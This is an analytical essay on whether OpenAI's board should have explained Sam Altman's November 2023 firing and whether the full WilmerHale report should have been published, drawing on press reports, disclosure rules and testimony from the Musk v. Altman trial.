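# Should OpenAI's board have explained Altman's 2023 firing and released the WilmerHale report?

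## What OpenAI's board said when it fired Altman, and what it was obliged to say

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive and co-founder, Sam Altman. It told the public little more than that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Altman got his job back within days. A new board then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate what had happened. In March 2024 the board published a short summary of the firm's findings but did not release the rest.

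For three years, people arguing about this have tended to conflate three questions: whether the directors were right to fire Altman, whether they owed anyone an explanation when they did, and whether their successors owed the public WilmerHale's findings. The answer to one doesn't settle the others, since someone can think the firing was justified and the silence around it a bad mistake, or think Altman should have stayed and still want to read what the lawyers found.

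### A non-profit in charge of a business

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a non-profit to ensure that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can, benefits all of humanity. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, written during the crisis over Altman's firing, they had also considered a government project and an ordinary start-up, but did not want a single for-profit company to hold the technology. They set out to raise $1 billion. Training large AI models turned out to cost far more than that, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company underneath the non-profit and let investors buy into it. The Mozilla Foundation, a charity, similarly owns the corporation behind the Firefox browser.

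The non-profit's board kept control of the new company, OpenAI LP, and could dismiss its head without asking the investors. Investors had to accept the same condition as employees, that OpenAI's founding charter "always comes first", as Fortune (2023) reported a week after the firing. They could not vote the directors out. The directors also had no fiduciary duty (a legal duty to act in someone else's interest) to earn them a return, as Fortune (2023) explained in an earlier article, on 20 November. By then Microsoft alone had invested more than $13 billion, and investors valued the company at as much as $90 billion.

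The directors did have a duty to the mission. On the day of the firing, they said their "fundamental governance responsibility" was to "advance OpenAI's mission and preserve the principles of its Charter".

The board that held this power had shrunk to six directors. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* lists three departures in 2023. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman left over possible conflicts with his investments, Shivon Zilis left in March without publicly giving a reason, and Will Hurd left in July to run for president. Three of the remaining directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board. The three independent directors, who neither worked at OpenAI nor held equity in it, were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown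 University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

The board had three insiders and three independent directors, so one insider could decide the matter. Sutskever sided with the independent directors, and those four, the prior board, removed Altman.

### Five days and two statements

On Friday 17 November the board fired Altman, made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive, and removed Brockman as chair. Brockman then quit the company. Negotiations over Altman's return continued through the weekend. On the night of Sunday 19 November the directors turned him down and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch (The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023). By Monday afternoon more than 95 percent of the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave, and Sutskever had apologised for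 his part in the firing. Late on Tuesday 21 November OpenAI announced a deal to bring Altman back. On 29 November the company made his return official, with a new board of three: Bret Taylor as chair, the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only member of the old board to stay (Metz, *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*, 2023).

During those five days the prior board explained itself twice.

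The board first explained the firing in a November 17 statement on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2023). Most of the statement covers Murati's qualifications, the search for a permanent successor and the history of the non-profit, and one sentence gives the reason for the dismissal. After "a deliberative review process", the directors had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". They added that they no longer had confidence in his ability to lead, and thanked him for his contributions.

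The directors did not say whether Altman's lack of candour concerned safety, money, personal conduct or something else, or when or how often it had occurred. "Not consistently candid" could mean anything from habitually leaving things out to outright lying, and they did not say which they meant. Nor did they describe their review or the evidence behind it, or explain why the problem required removing him that same afternoon. O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press that OpenAI declined to say what the alleged lack of candour was about.

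The prior board released an awkward amount of information when it publicly accused Altman, one of the best-known executives in the world, of something close to dishonesty without giving particulars. Announcing only his departure would have avoided the accusation, and a full account would have let people judge it.

Other people began to supply explanations, mostly by ruling things out. On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, who was not a director, wrote to staff that the decision had nothing to do with "malfeasance" or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He attributed it to a "breakdown in communications", according to Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023). The next evening Shear posted that the board had not acted "over any specific disagreement on safety". Neither man had taken part in the vote. Platformer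 concluded that the statements together came close to exonerating Altman. It is hard to disagree, because once misconduct and safety had both been ruled out, the board's phrase "not consistently candid" began to sound like a description of a personality clash.

The prior board gave its second explanation on Sunday night in a memo to staff, though people often describe it as a public statement. Outsiders know its wording because The New York Times saw a copy, and Deccan Herald's *OpenAI board stands by decision to force Sam Altman out* (2023) reprints the Times report. All four directors signed the memo, including Sutskever, who apologized hours later. They wrote that "Sam's behavior and lack of transparency in his interactions with the board" had "undermined the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". They added that Altman had lost their trust and that removing him was the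 "only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI".

The memo is blunter than the November 17 statement and goes a little further. "Behavior" covers more than candour, and the memo explains that candour mattered because directors cannot supervise the company if they cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them. That is a coherent ground for dismissal and does not depend on any single scandal, but outsiders would need examples to believe it, and the directors again cited none. They also addressed only the staff. Microsoft had learned of the firing one minute before the announcement and other investors had learned of it from social media, and none of them received anything further over the weekend.

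### Whether the law asked for more

The natural comparison is with a company whose shares trade on a US exchange. It must report a chief executive's departure within four business days on Form 8-K, a short public filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets. Item 5.02 of the form covers directors and senior officers.

Item 5.02(b) requires a company to report that its principal executive officer has retired, resigned or lost the post, but not to explain why. The SEC had originally proposed requiring the reasons too, but dropped that requirement in its *Final Rule* of 2004 after accepting commenters' concerns as valid. Some commenters said that a reason such as illness could needlessly embarrass the person leaving. Some feared that an officer who disputed the company's version might sue for defamation. Others thought that publishing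 a disagreement between two officers over policy or strategy would interfere with normal company decision-making.

The rule is strict about reporting a departure but leaves companies free to decide whether to explain it. SEC staff guidance (2017) counts even a chief operating officer who keeps the title but loses the duties as terminated, so a company cannot avoid the filing by leaving the title in place. *CEO and CFO Departures*, Audit Analytics' survey of filings from 2016 to 2018, found that the amount of information about executive departures "varies greatly", and the research firm could classify the reason for a departure only where the company had given one. When Jensen Huang resigned as head of the chipmaker Nvidia in November 2026, NVIDIA's announcement praised his "immeasurable contributions" but, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and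 Board Member* (2026), gave no reason.

Altman's case is more complicated because he was a director as well as chief executive. Paragraph (a) of the same item applies when a company removes a director "for cause", which in law roughly means for misconduct or a breach of duty. The company must then file a brief description of the circumstances. It must give the director a copy no later than the day it files, offer the chance to reply by letter, and publicly file any reply within two business days of receiving it.

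The prior board announced only that Altman would "leave the board of directors", without mentioning cause. Had OpenAI been a listed company, its lawyers would have had to decide which paragraph applied, and a removal for misleading fellow directors looks much like a removal for cause. Even then, the required "brief description" can be very brief, and the sentence about candour might have been enough. The larger difference would have been Altman's formal right to respond to it.

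None of these rules bound OpenAI. Its shares did not trade on any exchange and it did not file Forms 8-K. The SEC requires the form because markets need prompt information to price securities, and that reason fits OpenAI badly, since the non-profit had no securities. A US charity's main public filing is its annual tax return, Form 990. It lists the directors and senior staff and their pay, but has no question about why someone left. State attorneys general supervise charities and can investigate their directors, but that power does not oblige a board to publish its reasons for a dismissal.

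So the prior board appears to have said everything the law required. It announced the departure the same day and gave more of a reason than a listed company must give for dismissing a chief executive who is not also a director.

### What a non-profit board is for

The fullest expert account of such a board's duties came from David Schizer, whom Elon Musk's lawyers called on 7 May 2026 at the Oakland trial of *Musk v. Altman* (also known as *Musk v. OpenAI*). Musk, another of OpenAI's co-founders, had sued the company, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of turning a charity into a source of private wealth. Schizer is a former dean of Columbia Law School who has written on non-profit governance and spent three years running a non-profit with more than a thousand employees.

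According to courtroom reporting by Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, Schizer told the jury that a non-profit corporation has no owners and that its directors owe it care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission. They oversee the people who manage it day to day, and one of their most important tasks is to choose the chief executive and evaluate his or her work. If they conclude that the chief executive is not advancing the mission, Schizer said, it is appropriate to fire that person.

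Musk's side paid Schizer to testify. He charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 from the case so far. His opinions about OpenAI in particular also rested on facts that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him to assume, for example that Altman had released an AI model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct, or a failure to give it complete and reliable information. Those answers apply to OpenAI only if the assumed facts are true. His general description of a board's job doesn't depend on them, and it closely matches the reasoning of the Sunday memo.

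John Coates of Harvard Law School, one of the experts OpenAI called to rebut Schizer, told the jury that Schizer was repeatedly in error or flatly wrong. But in Local News Matters's account, Coates's criticisms concerned OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft and with its own for-profit arm, and he did not dispute that a board may dismiss a chief executive it cannot trust. The jury did not decide that question either. According to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, the jury, whose role was advisory, found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed his claims.

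Schizer's testimony therefore supports the prior board's authority to act and the idea that a chief executive owes directors the truth. It does not cover what directors owe anybody else. Evan Epstein, who runs the Center for Business Law at UC Law San Francisco and was one of the few legal academics to comment during the crisis, spoke to Fortune (2023) about governance in general, not disclosure. His warning that "bad governance can destroy a company" is still relevant, because a board can govern badly without breaking the law.

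There are at least two reasons to think that good governance required more explanation than the law did. First, the prior board could dismiss Altman on its own authority, but it could not run OpenAI without the staff or Microsoft, and it needed them to accept a decision whose grounds they did not know. Second, shareholders in a listed company who dislike an unexplained dismissal can sell their shares or vote against the directors. Nobody had any such remedy at OpenAI, whose board, in Fortune's phrase, "answers to no one". If the directors' only duty was to a mission on behalf of humanity, stating their reasons was one of the few ways to let anyone check that they were serving it rather than settling a quarrel.

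The same duty could also have been a reason to stay silent, if speaking would have exposed employees who had complained in confidence or drawn the non-profit into a lawsuit it could not afford. The fear of defamation claims was serious enough to influence the SEC in 2004, even for companies with far larger legal budgets than a charity's board. But anyone defending the silence on these grounds has to argue from the facts that it was best for OpenAI, not just that the law permitted it.

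## The demands for reasons in November 2023, and the case for the board's silence

The prior board could dismiss Altman without giving reasons, but in the five days after the firing, almost everyone whose cooperation it needed complained about how little it had said. Some wanted an explanation, some wanted Altman back whatever the explanation was, and others asked for an explanation while working for his return.

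### Who asked for what

At one meeting, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain why they had fired Altman or resign, and said the executive team would otherwise quit. The story comes from insiders who spoke to Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal for a book about OpenAI, and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises her account. A convincing explanation might therefore have kept the executives. But by Sunday, according to Fortune (2023), Murati and several colleagues were pressing the board to reinstate Altman and Brockman and then resign, a demand that no explanation would have met.

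The staff made their demands in an open letter on Monday 20 November. More than 500 of roughly 770 employees had signed when CBS News published *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to quit unless Sam Altman is reinstated*. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* put the number above 700, and the total later passed 750. The signatories told the directors that, despite many requests for specific facts, "you have never provided any written evidence". They threatened to join a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman, where Microsoft had assured them of jobs.

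The employees demanded that every director resign, that the board first appoint two new lead independent directors "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and that Altman and Brockman return. They did not ask to see the evidence. If the directors had answered on Monday afternoon with a complete file on Altman, they would have met none of these demands.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in May 2026 that he could not get clear answers from board members about their decision, and that there may have been some "jealousies". He thought a director should have called Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, before the firing. He called the whole episode "amateur city, as far as I was concerned" (Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*). Nadella was hardly neutral, since Musk was suing Microsoft too and Nadella had offered Altman a job the weekend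 after the firing. But his complaint that he never got a specific answer fits what OpenAI's executives and staff were saying in 2023.

Other investors mostly did not ask why the board had fired Altman. A group led by the venture firm Thrive Capital worked for his return, and Nadella indicated that he would not oppose it, according to Business Today's *OpenAi In 'Intense Discussions' To Unify Company* (2023). Vinod Khosla, an early backer, attributed the firing to the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'", a movement that tries to do the most good possible with money and careers and has funded much early work on AI risk. Toner, who had ties to the movement, replied after stepping down that the directors had not acted to slow OpenAI's work.

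Emmett Shear, whom the board hired as interim chief executive on Sunday night, said in his opening statement that the process and communications around the removal had been "handled very badly" and promised to hire an independent investigator within 30 days (Shear, 2023). Reuters' *OpenAI's interim CEO pledges probe into Altman's exit, reform management* (2023) presented the promise as an attempt to restore trust. Within a day or so, Bloomberg reported that Shear did not plan to stay unless the board could clearly communicate its reasoning to him. Horetski's *Emmett Shear threatening to leave OpenAI* describes this as a demand that the board prove wrongdoing, but the Bloomberg passage it quotes mentions only the board's reasoning.

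Shear had also written that he checked the reasons for the firing before he took the job. That seems to contradict the Bloomberg story, but the directors had probably told him something and he wanted it in writing, since other press accounts from those days describe him as unable to get written documentation. He left after about 72 hours, "deeply pleased" with Altman's return, as Taylor (2023) reported in *Emmett Shear lasted just 72 hours as Sam Altman’s replacement*.

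### The witness who would not sign

Murati led the executives who wanted the board to explain why it fired Altman, though she had supplied many of its reasons. Sutskever said in a sworn deposition in Musk's lawsuit that most or all of the screenshots in his 52-page memo about Altman came from her. Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the directors' own.

During the weekend Murati texted Nadella that she was "not putting [her] name on this". Field, in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, takes "this" to mean the Sunday memo in which the board stood by its decision, which is a reasonable inference from the timing. By Monday Murati's signature was the first on the staff letter.

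Murati's refusal badly hurt the directors. Three of the four did not work at OpenAI, and they were asking its employees to believe that the chief executive could not be trusted. She worked with Altman every day and could have said so from experience. Without her, the accusation looked like an outsiders' quarrel, and the directors could not cite their best source without exposing her.

According to Toner, Murati had said she did not want to stay on as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and had not grasped that her own support would do that. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, and did not realise "that she was the wind". Toner has an interest in this account because it shifts some of the blame for the board's failure onto Murati. In her deposition, Murati called her concerns "completely management related". She may never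 have thought they justified firing Altman.

The directors may also have explained the firing to Murati too late to persuade her. Drawing on Hagey's reporting, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI #12* (2025) that they did not tell her why they had fired Altman even while asking her to replace him. Murati's texts show that they told her eventually. At about 2:30 on Monday morning, in the exchange in which she wrote "Sam this is very bad", she told Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". Fortune (2026) also reported this exchange from the trial. But by then the directors had chosen Shear, and the staff letter was ready to send.

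### Secrecy before the vote

The board's secrecy up to Friday 17 November is much easier to justify than its silence afterwards, but its defenders often fail to distinguish the two.

Sutskever said in his deposition that he had not sent his memo to Altman because, if Altman had known of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He sent it only to the independent directors, by a form of disappearing email, because he feared a leak. Toner gave a similar reason for secrecy in a May 2024 podcast interview, saying that the directors told almost nobody outside their legal team because they expected Altman to fight them hard if he got any hint of the plan.

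They had grounds for this. In October Altman had tried to have Toner removed from the board over a research paper that contained some criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. Employees who complained about him approached directors warily because they feared what he would do if he found out, according to The Star's *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The directors also could not act without Sutskever's vote, and he reversed himself within three days once the pressure began.

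None of this explains why the directors stayed silent after the vote. Once they told Altman on Friday afternoon that he was fired, they had no plan left to hide from him. If they expected a fight, they had reason to prepare an explanation beforehand. They had been discussing his removal since earlier in the autumn, and the four of them and their lawyers could have drafted two pages without telling anyone else. Sutskever testified that the process "was rushed", which he attributed to the board's inexperience.

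### Silence after the vote

One reason directors have given for saying so little about Altman's conduct is that their case consisted of many small things. Toner has said that Altman could explain away any single incident, but that together the incidents left the board unable to trust him (Fortune (2024)). In 2026 she testified to a pattern of behaviour rather than one decisive act, according to trial coverage by Field and Lopatto.

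The directors were already thinking this way during the crisis. While negotiating his return, Altman offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views when lobbying to remove one of them. The Star reported that the directors worried an apology for one incident would make it sound like the only reason for the firing, when they believed the problems went deeper.

The board had some evidence that examples could backfire. Sutskever gave employees two during the weekend, both about things Altman had told the board regarding personnel. The staff were "unconvinced and furious", in the words of the Business Insider headline that Creak News reposted as *OpenAI's employees were given two explanations for why Sam Altman was fired* (2023). So the board did give examples, but they were weak and came orally from Sutskever, who changed sides within hours.

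But a pattern is a reason to give more detail. An employer who dismisses somebody for repeated lateness lists the dates, and nobody expects any one date to justify the dismissal. The directors asserted a pattern but withheld everything that would have let others see it. They could have described several incidents and said that their concern was the number of incidents.

A better defence of the board's silence is that it protected the executives who had come forward. This argument comes mainly from Hagey's reporting on the directors' thinking. In Mowshowitz's summary, the directors felt unable to disclose that their information came largely from Murati. People had confided in them at some risk, and if a board exposes its informants, others will not come forward. But as Mowshowitz points out, this cannot explain why the board kept its reasons from Murati herself.

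It also does not cover what the directors knew firsthand. According to The Star, Altman told some directors that McCauley had said Toner had "obviously got to go", and McCauley disputed it. An OpenAI spokesperson said this account "significantly differs" from Altman's memory of the conversations. Whoever is right, McCauley knew what she had said, and the directors could have described this without exposing any employee.

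Commentators have raised the risk of a defamation suit more than directors have. Under American law, a person suing for defamation must show that someone told others a damaging falsehood about them as fact. A public figure, as Altman surely was, must also show that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Such a case is hard to win, but a rich plaintiff can make it expensive to defend. The risk would have depended on what the directors published. Altman could hardly have sued confidently over an incident for which he had offered to apologise. Much of the Sutskever memo would have been riskier to publish, because it relied on Murati's accounts of what other executives had told her, and Sutskever testified that he had not checked several of them with the people concerned.

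The directors had already taken some of this risk, since saying publicly that a chief executive was not "consistently candid" damages his reputation with or without examples. Altman pushed for a statement clearing him of wrongdoing, and they refused. That would have contradicted their Friday announcement and might have helped him sue them over it. Altman had legal worries too, and texted Murati about the possibility of "crazy lawsuits against me".

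Outside observers have also guessed that the board's lawyers told it to say as little as possible. Lawyers often give that advice to limit liability, but the directors' most pressing danger was the company's collapse. Toner has publicly described different legal advice. She told the Wall Street Journal that a company lawyer warned her that the firing might bring OpenAI down, and that she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign immediately. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, reports that Toner called this an "intimidation tactic".

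The lawyer's warning was weaker than it sounded, because the directors owed their duty to the mission and not to the investors. But it had some force, because directors of a charity cannot let its main asset collapse without a good reason. The best protection against a claim that they did so is a record of their reasons, and the directors would have looked much safer if they could have shown one.

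Toner answered instead that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever, who was in the room, testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but that his answer at the time was "definitely 'No'". The staff quoted Toner's remark in their letter, which was one of the few specific things they had heard from a director all weekend.

### The argument among people worried about AI

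Researchers and writers who worry about the dangers of advanced AI had a particular stake in whether the board explained itself. Toner and McCauley had both worked in effective altruism, and without a stated reason, many people assumed the two had fired Altman out of fear of the technology. Hardly any of these researchers and writers defended the silence outright, but they disagreed about whether the firing was right and how much the silence mattered.

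Mowshowitz thinks that Altman's conduct justified firing him but that the directors "botched" the process, above all by failing to disclose information in time. He partly excused them at the time, saying that people who are given ten examples tend to judge the case by the weakest. He has since argued that dwelling on the board's incompetence is a distraction, because those directors are gone and Altman still runs the company.

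Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the directors meant well but were wrong to fire Altman, because the problems were not severe enough. He argued in 2024 that even if they had been right, they had a duty to give a clear and convincing explanation to everyone with a stake in OpenAI, not only its employees. He and Mowshowitz both think the directors needed to explain themselves to keep the decision from being reversed.

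The "weakest example" theory got a small test in May 2024, when Toner began to give examples in public. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, called them "absolutely damning" of Altman. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon asked, "How is it damning?" and much of the argument that followed was about one of the milder examples, that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. So the directors' fear was realistic. But the examples persuaded some people, and the board had given those people no examples in November 2023.

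### Four courses open on Friday evening

Suppose the directors had met again a few hours after the announcement, with the memo in front of them, to decide what to say next.

The board could have said nothing more, which is close to what it did. Its silence protected Murati and the other executives, at least for a while. It left Toner and McCauley exposed, because people who had been given no reasons for the firing scrutinized the directors instead. It also let Lightcap and Shear define the dispute by saying what it was not about.

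A private briefing for Nadella and the senior executives would have been safer than publication. The defamation risk would have been lower, because American law gives some protection to statements made in good faith to people who share a legitimate interest in the subject. The directors could have kept to incidents they knew first-hand, though colleagues might still have guessed Murati's role. They would have had to assume that Altman would hear all of it, since by Sunday night Murati was texting him about her conversations with the board.

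The board could have gained a lot by explaining itself. The executives had said they would accept an explanation, and Nadella did not announce until the early hours of Monday that Microsoft would hire Altman. That offer made the staff's threat to leave believable. If Nadella had heard a serious case for the firing on Friday, he might have waited, though he had Microsoft's investment to protect and might have backed Altman anyway.

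The main risk of publishing two or three documented incidents would have been to the directors themselves, who could have faced a lawsuit and denials from Altman. The choice of incidents would have mattered a lot. Sutskever's examples about personnel sounded petty, and the dispute over what McCauley had said might have too. A stronger candidate was Toner's discovery that a safety committee had approved only one of three changes to GPT-4, though Altman had told the board it had approved all three. She had found that out herself, and people outside the company could see why it mattered. Publishing it would not have won over most of the staff, but it would have made the firing much harder to dismiss as a breakdown in communication.

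Releasing the Sutskever memo would have given the staff the written evidence they complained they never received, but it would have been by far the most damaging option. The memo would have immediately identified Murati and other executives whose private remarks she had passed on, and it included second-hand claims about how Altman and Brockman had left earlier jobs. Altman's supporters could have picked out the weakest page and ignored the rest, and Sutskever might well have disowned the memo by Monday.

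A private briefing on Friday night, followed by a short public account of incidents the directors could vouch for personally, looks like the best of these options. Protecting sources and avoiding lawsuits are good reasons to keep the memo private, but they don't rule out either step.

### Whether the staff would have revolted anyway

One reply is that no explanation would have worked. Many employees held equity, and OpenAI was weeks away from a share sale that valued the company at $86 billion. They could lose that money if Altman left and the company shrank. Platformer's Casey Newton thought the silence had made Altman the hero of the story, but he also thought the board "was never going to win a fight with him", however well it communicated.

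A good deal supports this, because the pressure on the board had several causes other than its silence. Microsoft's job offer let employees sign the letter without fear of unemployment. Toner has said that staff saw a choice between Altman's return and the end of OpenAI, and that people were afraid to cross him. Altman was also helping to manage the pressure, and texted Murati to ask whether it was time to send the board the letter.

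Still, the threat worked because it was nearly unanimous, and staff could easily agree when they had heard only one side. A week after Altman's return, Semafor reported that the lack of detail was still unnerving some employees, and that a number had begun looking for jobs at competitors even after it was clear he would return. If even one or two hundred had waited to weigh a real explanation before signing, the directors would have had a stronger negotiating position.

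I suspect Altman would have returned in most scenarios, but on less favourable terms. Even with little leverage, the directors refused to clear him of wrongdoing and pushed for D'Angelo to keep his seat. One person told Bloomberg that they wanted someone at the company who would remember what had happened.

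## The WilmerHale inquiry and the decision to publish only a summary

The directors who left the board in November 2023 agreed to go on the condition that there be an outside investigation of the affair, according to Ronan Farrow, who spent a year and a half reporting on Altman for The New Yorker with Andrew Marantz. Farrow described this in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, an April 2026 interview with The Verge about the New Yorker article.

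### Who ran the inquiry

Taylor and Summers interviewed several law firms and on 8 December 2023 chose WilmerHale, a large American firm known for corporate investigations. Partners Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin led the review, which Taylor promised would be "effective and timely" (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023)). The firm reported to a Special Committee of the new board.

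This is a normal arrangement. WilmerHale's *Handling Internal Investigations* (2016), a guide for companies, recommends that management oversee most inquiries but suggests a board committee when senior managers' conduct is at issue, since they might otherwise supervise an investigation of themselves. But the arrangement depends on the committee's independence. Farrow described its members as two directors whom Altman had helped install. They also had to recommend whether the board should endorse Altman's rehiring, and they owed their own seats to the deal that brought him back. Taylor and Summers had reputations to protect and may well have been fair, but outsiders had good reason to want to see the evidence.

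Simon Gaugush, a former federal prosecutor in private practice, said the probe "feels more like a showpiece" to restore the confidence of investors and employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023). WilmerHale had been at work for only 12 days, so Gaugush was commenting on why companies commission such inquiries and could not yet judge this one's quality.

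According to OpenAI, WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the prior board, their advisers and OpenAI executives. The firm examined problems brought to the prior board and others it identified itself, OpenAI said. On 8 March 2024, three months after hiring the firm, OpenAI announced that the review was complete. It also announced Altman's return to the board, three new directors (Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo), a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers.

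### The findings

The findings take up little more than 200 words of that announcement.

WilmerHale concluded that the November 17 statement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". On this finding, the directors fired Altman because they believed he was "not consistently candid", and were not hiding another reason. That counts in their favour, but it leaves open whether their belief was correct.

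The lawyers also found that a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the prior board had led to the firing. This is more neutral than the prior board's accusation that Altman lacked candour, because trust can break down when one person lies, when another is too suspicious, or both. OpenAI did not say which of these WilmerHale thought had happened.

According to OpenAI, WilmerHale found that the firing did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to "investors, customers, or business partners". Lightcap and Shear had ruled out many of these reasons during the first weekend. But the list doesn't mention statements to the directors themselves, and the prior board had complained about what Altman told them. The finding also concerns only the directors' motives, so it doesn't mean that WilmerHale examined OpenAI's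 safety practices and found them sound.

WilmerHale criticised the prior board's process more than its intentions. It found that the directors had believed removing Altman would ease "internal management challenges" and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. OpenAI did not describe those challenges. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry, or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. These are serious faults in a dismissal, even if every complaint against him was true.

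Finally, WilmerHale found that the prior board "acted within its broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

### What "did not mandate removal" means

WilmerHale concluded that firing Altman was within the prior board's discretion, but that nothing required it. Similarly, an employer that catches a manager misleading colleagues might reasonably either dismiss the manager or give a warning.

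The middle ground could include both a chief executive who was a bit careless in what he told directors and one who deceived them repeatedly. Hardly any law obliges a board to dismiss its chief executive, so if WilmerHale was asking whether the board had a legal obligation to remove Altman, he could pass that test easily. If it was asking whether any sensible board could have kept him, the finding is more informative. OpenAI did not say which standard the lawyers had applied.

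Some readers have argued that the lawyers can't have found that Altman lied, because lying to a board would surely mandate removal. This is a reasonable guess, but it depends entirely on the lawyers' standard for mandating removal, which the summary doesn't give. The finding that the November 17 statement was accurate is also weak evidence against their argument.

Several news reports treated the phrase as an acquittal. Good Morning America said Altman's removal "wasn't warranted". Gerut (2024) wrote in Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that the review had found the board should not have fired him, which is hard to reconcile with the review's finding that the board acted within its discretion. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) made an equally strong claim, although the article more carefully described Altman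 as cleared of wrongdoing "that would have mandated being fired".

This was a predictable effect of publishing so little. OpenAI announced the findings together with the board's "full confidence" in Altman, and readers had no other information for judging how bad his conduct had been.

### How OpenAI presented the result

Taylor and Altman spoke to reporters on the day of the announcement. O'Brien and Hadero reported for the Associated Press that Altman said he was "pleased this whole thing is over" and complained about "people with an agenda" leaking information. He also apologised for a dispute with a former director, saying he could have handled it "with more grace and care".

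Taylor told the reporters the review had concluded that the prior board "acted in good faith". That phrase does not appear in the March 2024 summary, although the finding about the directors' intentions comes close. Taylor's statement was a meaningful concession to people whom many in the industry had treated as reckless.

In its announcement, OpenAI gave no reason for publishing only a summary, and O'Brien and Hadero report none from the call. *Stop focusing on the AI drama* (Jones, 2024) reports that two weeks later Taylor was urging people to ignore the drama in the AI world. The company's position seems to have been that the board had investigated, reached a unanimous view and wanted to move on.

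Toner and McCauley did not dispute the findings in detail. In a joint statement that O'Brien and Hadero reported, they wished the new board well and said they had told the investigators that nobody should accept "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight". They named nobody, but they almost certainly meant Altman.

Their statement shows the largest gap in the summary. At least two of the people who voted to fire Altman had spoken to WilmerHale about deception and manipulation. The lawyers must have formed some view of whether those directors were right, but OpenAI published nothing about it. Gerut similarly complained that the summary "stopped short of explaining" where the loss of trust came from.

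Not everyone was surprised. The writer Gwern Branwen, in *An OA update* (2024), remarked that OpenAI was keeping back the full report, as predicted.

### The case for keeping the findings private

Since OpenAI did not defend its decision, the defence has to come from the general practice of companies and their lawyers.

Much of the case for publishing only a summary rests on attorney-client privilege, which lets a client withhold confidential communications with its lawyers from its opponents. Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, told Bloomberg Law that boards like to hire law firms for investigations partly because privilege protects their findings. He added that publicising the findings is generally not in a company's interest. A company that discloses part of what its lawyers told it may waive the privilege, and an opponent can then argue that it must hand over the rest on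 the same subject.

OpenAI has faced a similar dispute in another lawsuit, which Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) describes. Authors suing OpenAI for copyright infringement wanted to know why it had deleted datasets made from pirated books. OpenAI first said that it had not been using them. When the authors sought evidence about that reason, OpenAI claimed privilege, and the authors asked the court to order disclosure. A company's lawyers could conclude from this that it is safer to explain nothing.

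OpenAI faced a real danger from lawsuits in March 2024. Musk had first sued the company about a week before the announcement, and the SEC was reportedly examining whether it had misled investors. A detailed account of Altman's conduct would have helped both, and Altman or someone else might also have sued for defamation.

The witnesses also needed protection, for the same reason as the prior board's informants, and they needed more of it because Altman was back in charge.

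These are good reasons to withhold interview notes and legal advice. They are weaker reasons for publishing only 200 words of findings.

Privilege protects communications with lawyers, but not the underlying facts. In July 2025, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered OpenAI to give Musk documents about Altman's firing because they were relevant to his case (MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025)). Musk's lawyers could therefore learn a good deal about the episode whatever the new board published. The board's silence did more to keep the facts from the public and the staff, who couldn't demand documents, than from Musk.

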